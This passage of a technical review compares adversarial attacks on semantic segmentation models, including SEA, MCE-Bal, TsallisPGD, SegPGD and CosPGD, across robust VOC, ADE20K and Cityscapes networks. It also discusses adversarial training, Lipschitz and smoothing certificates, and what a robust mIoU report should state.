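SEA combines the MCE, MCE-Bal and Jensen-Shannon runs. Its largest improvement over the best of the five single attacks was on the robust VOC model at 8/255, where it lowered mIoU to 34.6%, compared with 38.4% for the best single attack. At 12/255, the figures were 5.5% and 6.7%. On the ADE20K models, the improvement never exceeded 0.8 points. At 4/255 on the robust VOC model, SEA left mIoU at 64.9%, 0.1 points higher than SegPGD, which is not one of its three runs.

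SEA lowered mIoU by up to 10.3 points more than SegPGD and up to 20.9 points more than CosPGD. These are the largest differences that Croce and colleagues report, but SEA uses three runs of 300 steps, while the other attacks use one run each. SEA also selects attacked images separately for each score, so a single set of images may not produce both the 71.7% accuracy and the 34.6% mIoU reported for the robust VOC model at 8/255.

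The selection can lower mIoU considerably even when no objective uses class weights. On the robust VOC model, selecting between MCE and Jensen-Shannon gave a lower mIoU than MCE-Bal alone at both 8/255 (35.2% against 38.4%) and 12/255 (6.0% against 6.7%). Choosing between finished attacks by their effect on mIoU can thus partly replace an objective aimed at mIoU, but it requires running a second attack.

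Croce and colleagues also compared their attacks with ALMAProx, which searches for the smallest perturbation that misclassifies 99% of an image's pixels. They used 160 VOC images and counted those on which an attack failed to reach 99% within a given radius. On a normally trained model, MCE, SEA and ALMAProx performed similarly. On the robust model at a radius of 32/255, ALMAProx failed on 77% of the images and MCE on none, although MCE used fewer steps (300 against 500). This measure ignores class, so it can't be used to judge the value of the weights.

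### TsallisPGD with a common optimiser

Matyasko and colleagues ran all their attacks with SEA's optimiser and 300 steps, so any difference should come from the objective. They attacked seven models at three radii each, which makes 21 settings, and ranked the six attacks from 1 (lowest score) to 6 in each setting. The average ranks were:

| Attack | Rank by accuracy | Rank by mIoU |
|---|---|---|
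| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| MCE | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank on both scores and the lowest mIoU in 13 of the 21 settings. However, nine of those 13 were ties at one decimal place, and in the other four it led the next attack by at most 0.4 points. It lost by at most 0.7 points in the remaining eight settings. Average ranks don't reflect how small these margins are, because a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of ten.

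Comparing the $q = 1$ run with the cross-entropy baseline gives a rough measure of the noise in the paper's results, since both use ordinary cross-entropy and should match. On the DDC-AT model for Cityscapes at 0.5/255, the two runs left mean IoU at 21.0% and 20.0%, a larger difference than any lead TsallisPGD had over the second-best attack. On the robust VOC and ADE20K models, they agreed within 0.3 points.

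TsallisPGD's advantage over plain cross-entropy is much larger than this noise. On the robust VOC model at 12/255, cross-entropy left 23.2% mIoU and TsallisPGD left 9.7%. Any objective that shifts weight away from confidently misclassified pixels achieves most of this gain; MCE left 10.1%, SegPGD 11.6% and CosPGD 12.6%.

Runs with a fixed $q$ help explain why several objectives give such similar results. The best $q$ depends on the radius. On the robust VOC model, $q = 0.5$ gave the lowest mIoU at 4/255 and $q = 0$ at 8/255, while $q = -1$ and $q = -2$ tied for the lowest at 12/255. Lower values of $q$ favour pixels the model still classifies correctly, as masking does, and masking also worked best at large radii. The trend is less regular on the other two models tested.

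Raising $q$ during the run avoids having to choose a fixed value. TsallisPGD's schedule beat the best fixed $q$ in seven of nine settings, but by at most one point. Combining runs with different fixed values of $q$ lowered mIoU further than the schedule did in all nine settings, by up to 2.7 points.

### MCE-Bal and TsallisPGD side by side

Matyasko and colleagues did not test MCE-Bal, but their paper and that of Croce and colleagues share three robust models and three radii. In the table, each pair of figures for Jensen-Shannon and MCE gives the result from Croce and colleagues first and the one from Matyasko and colleagues second. All figures are mIoU in percent:

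| Model | Radius | MCE-Bal | TsallisPGD | Jensen-Shannon | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC UPerNet | 4/255 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.9 / 64.8 | 65.9 / 65.8 |
| | 8/255 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 41.3 / 41.5 | 40.6 / 40.4 |
| | 12/255 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 15.1 / 15.2 | 10.3 / 10.1 |
| ADE20K UPerNet | 4/255 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| | 8/255 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 / 7.3 | 6.6 / 7.5 |
| | 12/255 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
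| ADE20K Segmenter | 4/255 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 16.6 / 16.6 | 17.8 / 17.8 |
| | 8/255 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.7 / 7.7 | 8.5 / 8.5 |
| | 12/255 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 / 2.1 | 2.2 / 2.1 |

MCE-Bal lowered mIoU more than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. TsallisPGD lowered it more in the other two, by 2.7 points on the VOC model at 4/255 and marginally on the ADE20K UPerNet at 12/255. But TsallisPGD lowered pixel accuracy more in all nine settings, as one would expect, since the two attacks target different scores. On the VOC model at 8/255, for example, pixel accuracy was 72.8% under TsallisPGD and 77.4% under MCE-Bal.

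Comparing numbers across papers is risky because small differences in preprocessing or code can change a robust score. The attacks that both papers ran provide a check. The Jensen-Shannon results differ by at most 0.2 points, and so do the MCE results in eight of nine settings. The exception is the ADE20K UPerNet at 8/255, where MCE left a mean IoU of 6.6% in one paper and 7.5% in the other. Even if MCE-Bal's 5.3% were too low by the same 0.9 points, it would still be below TsallisPGD's 7.1%. But on the VOC model at 8/255, the lead of 0.6 points is too small to establish which attack is stronger.

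Croce and colleagues trained all three models adversarially, starting from image classifiers that were already robust, and none of the models segments Cityscapes images. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack would work best on street scenes, on normally trained networks or on models with other defences.

TsallisPGD changes how a pixel's weight depends on confidence and MCE-Bal changes how it depends on class, so the two could be combined by multiplying each pixel's Tsallis loss by $1/N_y$. This would need no mask. No published test of this combination appears to exist.

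### How much comes from the optimiser

Croce and colleagues ran their own objectives with APGD and a shrinking radius, but they ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD and a fixed step size, which they had tuned. Their comparison with these two attacks therefore mixes the effect of the objective with that of the optimiser. Matyasko and colleagues ran both attacks with the stronger optimiser, so the shared models show what changes (mIoU in percent):

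| Model | Radius | SegPGD, fixed step | SegPGD, APGD | CosPGD, fixed step | CosPGD, APGD | Cross-entropy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC UPerNet | 8/255 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 47.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| | 12/255 | 15.8 | 11.6 | 26.4 | 12.6 | 23.2 |
| ADE20K UPerNet | 8/255 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| | 12/255 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| ADE20K Segmenter | 8/255 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
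| | 12/255 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

On the VOC model at 12/255, CosPGD reduced mean IoU to 26.4% with fixed-step PGD and to 12.6% with APGD and a shrinking radius. MCE-Bal's lead shrinks from 19.7 points to 5.9 over CosPGD, and from 9.1 to 4.9 over SegPGD. A general difference in how the papers evaluated the models is unlikely to explain these changes, because their Jensen-Shannon and MCE results agree closely.

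The optimiser can matter more than the objective. In all nine shared settings, including those at 4/255, plain cross-entropy with APGD and a shrinking radius reduced mIoU further than CosPGD with fixed-step PGD. CosPGD also looked weaker than Jensen-Shannon in all 18 original settings, but it had the better average rank on both scores when both used the same optimiser.

For CosPGD, part of the change may come from the implementation, because Croce and colleagues computed its weights with a sigmoid, while other implementations use softmax. Results in *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) also suggest that versions differ. With the same 20-step PGD for both attacks, CosPGD left a lower mIoU on the attacked network than SegPGD in all ten cases, four on VOC and six on Cityscapes. It never did so in the 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested. The two studies also used different models and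 radii, so the cause remains uncertain. SegPGD gives a safer estimate of the optimiser's effect because its formula doesn't have this ambiguity.

With the optimiser held constant, one can follow the gain from each change to the attack. The cross-entropy figures below come from Matyasko and colleagues and the others from Croce and colleagues:

| Attack | VOC UPerNet, 12/255 | ADE20K UPerNet, 8/255 | ADE20K Segmenter, 8/255 |
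|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.2 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| MCE | 10.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| MCE-Bal | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| SEA (three runs) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

On the VOC model, the mask lowered mIoU by 12.9 points and the class weights lowered it by another 3.6. On the Segmenter, the mask lowered it by 0.9 points and the weights by another 2.9. ADE20K has 151 classes including the background, most of them rare, while VOC has 21, so the choice of which pixels to flip may matter more on ADE20K. But the two ADE20K models differ from each other, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network.

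### Objectives in later attack papers

No later study appears to have tested MCE-Bal against a new attack. The 2024 re-evaluation by Halmosi and colleagues used the first version of SEA, which had no class-weighted objective. In 2025, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* still described CosPGD as the state-of-the-art attack for pixel-wise prediction.

Papers that introduce attacks also still report mIoU, but compare their attacks only with ones whose objectives ignore class. On VOC at 8/255, EroSeg outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that concentrates on object regions and their boundaries, at every number of steps from 3 to 50. It brought mIoU below 3% by the tenth step. When mIoU falls so close to zero so quickly, the comparison mainly measures speed and gives little evidence of which attack would leave the lowest mIoU on a robust model after 300 steps.

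The same paper used attacks to compare training methods, where small differences matter more. On VOC, DeepLabv3 kept 26.59% mIoU under 20-step PGD when trained with seven-step EroSeg attacks, and 26.01% when trained with RP-PGD. A stronger attack could easily reverse a lead of 0.6 points. On the robust VOC UPerNet at 8/255, replacing cross-entropy with MCE-Bal in the attack lowered mIoU by more than seven points, even though both attacks used 300 steps and the better optimiser.

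Several recent papers study transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to another network. FSPGD, by Park and colleagues, changes the network's intermediate features instead of its outputs. It pushes the attacked image's features away from the clean image's and makes regions of the same class less alike. Its baselines include SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, but no objective aimed at mIoU. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, adapt the surrogate's weights during the attack and learn a good starting perturbation. Their segmentation-specific baselines also include SegPGD and CosPGD, and none is aimed at mIoU.

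MCE-Bal would not necessarily do well in such a comparison, because strength on the attacked network does not guarantee transfer. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on a PSPNet for VOC and applied them to a DeepLabv3 with a different backbone and a clean mIoU of 82.88%:

| Attack | mIoU on the PSPNet | mIoU on the DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.72 | 59.41 |
| SegPGD | 5.41 | 58.95 |
| CosPGD | 1.84 | 64.37 |
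| RP-PGD | 0.38 | 69.96 |
| FSPGD | 3.39 | 16.84 |

RP-PGD was the strongest of the five attacks on the PSPNet and the weakest on the DeepLabv3. Class weights might improve or reduce transfer, and the white-box results for MCE-Bal cannot show which.

Black-box attacks that query the target are a partial exception to the neglect of mIoU. The Discrete Linear Attack of 2024 uses mIoU to decide which changes to keep, but *SegPAR*, published two years later, counts changed pixels instead. For baselines, *SegPAR* adapted two attacks on classifiers, PointWise and SparseEvo, and counted them as successful once a minimum share of labels had changed. On Cityscapes, *SegPAR* lowered SegFormer's mIoU to 34.1%, compared with 56.6% for the best of its three black-box baselines. On SETR, another transformer network, the figures were 48.1% and 52.7%. All four attacks could have used mIoU against the clean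 prediction as their reward, and it is unclear how much further that might have lowered the score.

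## What a robust mean IoU figure shows

A robust mIoU of 30% shows that some perturbations within the radius reduce the model's mIoU to 30%, but others might reduce it further. Low figures are therefore more conclusive than high ones. If even a weak attack leaves only 1%, the model is not robust, and no further test can change that. A figure of 30% could come from a robust model or from a poor attack. Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. If attacks leave one model at 35% and another at 30%, the first may still have the lower worst-case mIoU.

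### A defence that looked robust

In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), which adds extra branches to the network during training and fills half of each batch with attacked images. DDC-AT models scored almost as well on clean images as normally trained models and seemed substantially more robust. Halmosi and colleagues found this combination suspicious because robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

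They attacked DeepLabv3 networks for Cityscapes at a radius of 8/255. The table gives the image-wise mIoU (%) of three of these networks under some of the attacks. PDPGD, like ALMAProx, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of damage. PAdam-Cos uses the Adam optimiser to make the logits less similar to the one-hot vector of the true class.

| Attack | Normally trained | DDC-AT | Trained only on attacked images |
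|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 |
| Dense Adversary Generation, step 0.001 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| Dense Adversary Generation, step 0.003 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 33.5 |
| PDPGD | 1.5 | 11.2 | 32.3 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Worst of ten attacks per image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 |

An evaluator who ran only the first attack would rank DDC-AT as the most robust of the three models, 40 points ahead of normal training. PAdam-Cos removes that lead. The third model scores lower than DDC-AT under the first attack, but it is the only one with any robustness left at the end.

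Croce and colleagues tested a DDC-AT model for PASCAL VOC at smaller radii. At 2/255, SegPGD reduced its mIoU to 2.2% and SEA reduced it to 0.1%. Halmosi and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that breaks such models and found that DDC-AT models withstood changes below about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for normally trained models. Both values are smaller than one colour level in an ordinary image file, so the difference has no practical value.

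### Ten attacks on 22 robust models

DDC-AT was one of four training methods in the re-evaluation by Halmosi and colleagues, which covered 22 adversarially trained models and six normally trained ones. They ran ten attacks on each model, all limited to 8/255:

- Two attacks use the Adam optimiser, one with cross-entropy and one with cosine similarity.
- Four come from the first version of SEA.
- Four search for the smallest sufficient perturbation: ALMAProx, PDPGD and Dense Adversary Generation with two step sizes. If the result exceeded the radius, Halmosi and colleagues shrank it to fit, which may have weakened these attacks.

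For each image, they kept the attack that did the most damage. The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC with the background included. The first six models are PSPNets. The last two are UPerNets that use the tiny and small versions of the ConvNeXt backbone. Halmosi and colleagues call these two SEA-AT, although Croce and colleagues trained them with PGD attacks, not SEA.

| Training | Attacked images per batch | Dataset mIoU, clean | Dataset mIoU, attacked | Image-wise mIoU, clean | Image-wise mIoU, attacked |
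|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 68.9 | 0.0 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 67.5 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 66.7 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 0.1 |
| SegPGD | Half | 51.6 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.1 |
| PGD | All | 24.3 | 5.4 | 37.0 | 11.4 |
| SegPGD | All | 23.3 | 5.9 | 36.1 | 13.3 |
| SEA-AT-Tiny | All | 72.1 | 32.8 | 74.1 | 13.2 |
| SEA-AT-Small | All | 73.5 | 32.7 | 75.1 | 12.9 |

Every model trained on half-adversarial batches ended with near-zero mIoU under attack, on both Cityscapes and VOC. The share of attacked images is probably the cause, because the training setups in the two PGD rows differ only in that share. Training only on attacked images produced some robustness but cut dataset mIoU on clean images from 66.7% to 24.3%. Halmosi and colleagues did not try shares between half and all.

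Training only on attacked images does not guarantee robustness. Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on VOC this way for 50 epochs, with two attack steps per image, and SEA reduced its mIoU to 0.1% at 4/255.

The attacks also differed in which models they damaged most. On the DDC-AT PSPNet for VOC, one of the two Adam attacks was the strongest on 82% of the images. On SEA-AT-Tiny, one of the four SEA attacks was the strongest on 87%. An evaluator who chose a single attack based on results from one of these models would have picked a poor one for the other.

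The 32.8% for SEA-AT-Tiny is still only an upper bound on robust mIoU. The true value could be lower because none of the ten attacks weights pixels by class, and choosing the worst attack for each image separately does not minimise mIoU over the dataset. However, the published version of SEA, which has a class-weighted attack and a greedy search, gave a similar result. It reduced mIoU from 75.2% to 34.6% on a model with the same training recipe, leaving 46% of the clean score, compared with 45% for the ten attacks. The ratios are easier to compare than the scores because the two groups resized and cropped the images differently.

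### Are small objects sacrificed?

Under attack, SEA-AT-Tiny and the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images have almost the same image-wise mIoU, 13.2% and 13.3%, but their dataset mIoUs are 32.8% and 5.9%. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this difference to a size bias in the SEA-AT models, which still segment large objects under attack but lose small ones. Large objects supply most of the pixels in dataset mIoU, so the pooled score stays fairly high even if the attack erases every small object. The predicted masks support this explanation. In one example, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large bird intact.

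However, size bias probably does not explain the whole gap. The supplement to the paper lists each attack separately, and the weakest of the ten had these effects on SEA-AT-Tiny:

| Score | Clean | Weakest attack | All ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 92.8 | 92.4 | 71.8 |
| Dataset mIoU | 72.1 | 69.1 | 32.8 |
| Image-wise mIoU | 74.1 | 20.0 | 13.2 |

An attack that changed pixel accuracy by only 0.4 points lowered image-wise mIoU by 54 points. The model cannot lose that much just by missing objects. Wang and colleagues count about 2.5 of the 21 classes in an average VOC image, and the accuracies with and without background imply a background IoU of around 90%. If the model missed every object in every image, image-wise mIoU would still be roughly 0.9/2.5, or 36%, from the background alone.

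Stray pixels in absent classes are a more likely cause. The paper's formula averages over all classes and does not specify how to score a class that is absent from an image. Suppose a class that is predicted but absent counts as zero, and an image has IoUs of 90% for background and 80% for a dog. One stray pixel in each of six other classes then reduces the image's mIoU from 85% to 170%/8, or about 21%. A difference in how the clean and attacked scores were computed could also produce such a drop.

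The masks show that the attacks erase small objects, but the gap between 32.8% and 13.2% does not measure how often this happens. Rescoring the attacked images without the absent classes would separate the two effects. A more direct test would group the objects by size and report the share of pixels in each group that the model still labels correctly.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The SEA-AT models are trained with a method that Croce and colleagues call PIR-AT. A segmentation network consists of a backbone, which extracts features, and a decoder, which turns them into labels. Developers usually start from a backbone already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. PIR-AT starts from an ImageNet classifier that was adversarially trained, then trains the whole segmentation network on attacked images.

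The normally trained ConvNeXt backbone classified 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly but none at a radius of 4/255. The robust one managed 72.7% and 49.5%. Croce and colleagues trained segmentation models from both, using PGD with cross-entropy at 4/255, and evaluated them with SEA. The table gives dataset mIoU in percent for UPerNets with the tiny ConvNeXt backbone:

| Dataset | Backbone at start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
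|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Normal | 2 | 50 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VOC | Robust | 2 | 50 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| VOC | Normal | 2 | 300 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| VOC | Normal | 5 | 50 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 | 4.7 |
| VOC | Robust | 5 | 50 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| VOC | Normal | 5 | 300 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 5.1 |
| ADE20K | Normal | 5 | 128 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
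| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| ADE20K | Robust | 5 | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, training from the robust backbone gave an mIoU of 60.8% at 4/255, while training from the normal one gave no robustness. With five steps, 50 epochs from the robust backbone gave about the same result as 300 epochs from the normal one. Training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much compute as normal training, so a sixfold reduction in epochs is a significant saving. This saving doesn't count the compute used to train the robust classifier, which Croce and colleagues downloaded.

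The models lose most of their mIoU beyond the radius used in training. On VOC, the PIR-AT model kept 86% of its clean mIoU at 4/255, 46% at 8/255 and 7% at 12/255. On ADE20K, it kept only about half at 4/255. Any claim that PIR-AT models are robust therefore needs to specify the dataset and the radius.

The choice of attack can distort a ranking of models. Gu and colleagues reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 under 100 steps of SegPGD for a PSPNet trained with SegPGD, while the PIR-AT PSPNet has 11.2% under SEA, a different attack. The SegPGD-trained model was not public, so nobody could run SEA on it. When Halmosi and colleagues trained their own version with the published code and half-adversarial batches, ten attacks reduced its mIoU to 0.02%.

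### Why a good attack loss can be a poor training loss

Croce and colleagues got no better results from adversarial training with their attack losses than with cross-entropy. They attribute this to the same properties that make the Jensen-Shannon divergence useful in an attack.

Adversarial training uses a loss in two places. First, an attack changes the image to maximise a loss. Then the optimiser changes the network's weights to minimise a loss on the attacked image. The two losses can be different.

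Second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives little weight to confident errors. This is a serious fault because the optimiser then does little to correct the worst mistakes.

Masked cross-entropy is an even worse training loss. It drops to zero for any pixel the network misclassifies, so getting a borderline pixel wrong lowers the total. A network that mislabels every pixel has zero loss and no gradient to learn from.

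This objection does not apply to adversarial training, where the loss only determines which images the network trains on. Halmosi and colleagues' results suggest that a better attack can help in training. Among their models trained only on attacked images, replacing PGD with SegPGD raised dataset mIoU under the ten attacks from 16.4% to 20.3% for the Cityscapes PSPNet and from 15.7% to 20.7% for DeepLabv3. On VOC the gain was only about 0.5 points.

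The benefit may be small because training attacks are short. The new losses mainly help once many pixels are wrong, and five steps at 4/255 may not cause enough errors. On VOC, even the full SEA left the PIR-AT model with 88.6% pixel accuracy at that radius, so a mask would remove few pixels. This explanation is less convincing for ADE20K, where the model mislabels about 30% of the pixels before any attack.

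### Certificates give a lower bound

A model's mean IoU under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case mean IoU, and a certificate gives a proven lower bound. For example, if an attack reduces mean IoU to 35% and a certificate guarantees at least 20%, the true worst case lies between 20% and 35%.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compute such guarantees for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

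$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for all images $x$ and $x'$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can therefore change the logits of all pixels together by a total length of at most $L\epsilon$.

Suppose the highest logit at a pixel leads the second highest by $M$. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the first by $M/2$ and raise the second by $M/2$, which is a change of length $M/\sqrt{2}$. Flipping this pixel therefore requires a perturbation of length at least $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$. Call this the cost $r_a$ of pixel $a$. Changes at different pixels affect different logits, so their squares add up, and an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

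$$\sum_a r_a^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

For pixel accuracy, the certificate comes from sorting the pixels by how much of the budget each takes to flip, then flipping them in order, smallest first, until the budget runs out. This is a simple case of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

Class IoU is harder because the attacker can lower it in two ways, by making the model miss pixels of the class or by adding false positives. Let $N_c$ be the number of pixels of class $c$, $m$ the number that the model misses and $q$ the number of false positives. The task is to minimise

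$$\frac{N_c - m}{N_c + q}$$

within the budget. A true positive costs as much as it takes for the runner-up class to overtake $c$, and a false positive as much as it takes for $c$ to overtake the current winner. Pixels that are already wrong cost nothing. Massena and colleagues try each possible number of missed pixels, taking the cheapest first, and spend the remaining budget on the cheapest false positives. They keep the split with the lowest IoU.

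Take a class with four pixels, all found, whose squared costs are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The cheapest possible false positives have squared costs of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the squared budget is 4:

| Missed pixels | Budget used | Budget left | False positives | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 66.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/6 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 40.0% |

A third missed pixel would exceed the budget, so the certified IoU is 40%. No perturbation of this length can push the IoU below 40%, and there may be none that brings it that low.

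Massena and colleagues applied the method to the class "person" in Cityscapes, which took 38 seconds for the whole test set:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.075 | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

At a radius of 0.1, the method certifies a pixel accuracy of 81.8% on Cityscapes. The IoU for "person" is much lower because people fill few pixels, so a small budget is enough to flip most of them in the calculation.

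These radii limit the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation, while 8/255 limits each colour value separately, so the two are not directly comparable. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million colour values. If every value changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 56, more than 500 times the largest radius in the table. With an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, an attacker who works with ordinary image files could change at most 650 of these values, by one level each. The certificates therefore give no useful lower bound for the attacks at 8/255.

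The method also certifies one class at a time, and Massena and colleagues report no certificate for mIoU. Averaging the certified IoUs over all classes would give a valid lower bound on an image's mIoU. The bound would be loose because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget separately on each class. Dataset mIoU pools pixel counts across images, so the lowest IoU in each image is not enough to bound it. An evaluator could separately compute the largest possible numbers of missed pixels and false positives in each image, then pool both, which would give a valid but even looser bound.

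One study tested how loose the certificates are by attacking 500 images from a dataset of cats and dogs with three segmentation attacks and comparing the remaining pixel accuracy with the certified value. The gap widened as the radius grew. One reason is that the calculation allows any change to the logits of length $L\epsilon$, including many that no change to the image can produce. For instance, neighbouring pixels share most of their input, so an attacker can't always flip one without affecting the other. Part of the gap may also exist because the attacks missed stronger perturbations. The comparison can't separate these causes, and it covers only pixel accuracy.

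The guarantee also requires a specially built network. Massena and colleagues constrained every layer of a DeepLabv3-style model to keep its Lipschitz constant small. When trained for accuracy alone, this model reached 51.8% mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 64.6% for the same architecture without constraints. It was still not robust enough to give useful certificates, so they trained the certified models differently, sacrificing more accuracy for robustness.

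Randomised smoothing works with ordinary networks. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The guarantee applies to the smoothed predictions, not to those of the original model. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 on Cityscapes, the smoothing method SegCertify certified a pixel accuracy of 83.1%, slightly more than the Lipschitz network. It took about a minute per image, while the Lipschitz network took a tenth of a second.

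For the PIR-AT models, only an upper bound on worst-case mIoU is known. SEA shows that the VOC model's worst-case mIoU at 8/255 is at most 34.6%, and no published certificate rules out a value of zero.

### What benchmark scores measure

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* takes the lowest of three dataset-wide scores, one each from 20-step PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, so it does not select the strongest attack for each image.

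At a radius of 8/255, almost all the models in the benchmark's main comparison failed completely, and stronger attacks could not change that finding. The benchmark cannot rank these models at that radius because their scores are all close to zero. A smaller radius would separate them better.

The benchmark also uses attacks limited in $\ell_2$ norm, which left some models with a substantial mIoU. Under these attacks, clean and attacked scores were strongly correlated. This result is less certain because it depends on differences between attacked scores, which are only upper bounds on robust mIoU. Models that resist 20 attack steps may fail under more steps or a different objective. The same caution applies to any adversarially trained model that scores well above zero in such a test.

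The benchmark analyses only mIoU, on the grounds that mIoU, class-averaged accuracy and pixel accuracy correlate strongly across models. That correlation supports using one score to compare models under a fixed attack, but not using pixel accuracy to choose the attack, since two attacks on the same model can leave similar pixel accuracies and very different mIoUs.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a robust mIoU only if the evaluator states how it came about. A report should include the following:

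1. **Score definition.** State whether the figure is dataset or image-wise mIoU, and preferably give both. For image-wise mIoU, state how the score treats absent classes.
2. **Background.** State whether the score and the attack objectives include it. For SEA-AT-Tiny, Halmosi and colleagues found that leaving out the background raised the attacked dataset mIoU from 32.8% to 43.1% but lowered the image-wise figure from 13.2% to 7.3%.
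3. **Image preparation.** Give the size, cropping and any averaging of predictions, and use the same procedure for clean and attacked images. In the original evaluations of DDC-AT and SegPGD training, only the clean images benefited from averaging with a mirrored copy, which raised their scores.
4. **Losses.** Name every attack objective, and the version of any ensemble such as SEA. Use at least one objective with class weights.
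5. **Iterations.** Give the number of steps per run, the number of runs and random starts, the optimiser and its step size, and any schedule for the radius. Show that doubling the steps on a sample of images hardly changes the result.
6. **Radii.** Name the norm and test several radii, including one small enough to leave much of the clean score intact and one large enough to bring it close to zero.
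7. **Selection rule.** Explain how the evaluation chose among the steps of a run and among the attacks on an image. Give the mIoU of each attack alone next to the combined figure.
8. **Per-class results.** List the clean and attacked IoU of every class with its pixel count. On a benchmark with 20 classes, an mIoU of 30% can mean that every class has an IoU of 30%, or that six classes are intact and the model no longer finds the other 14 at all.
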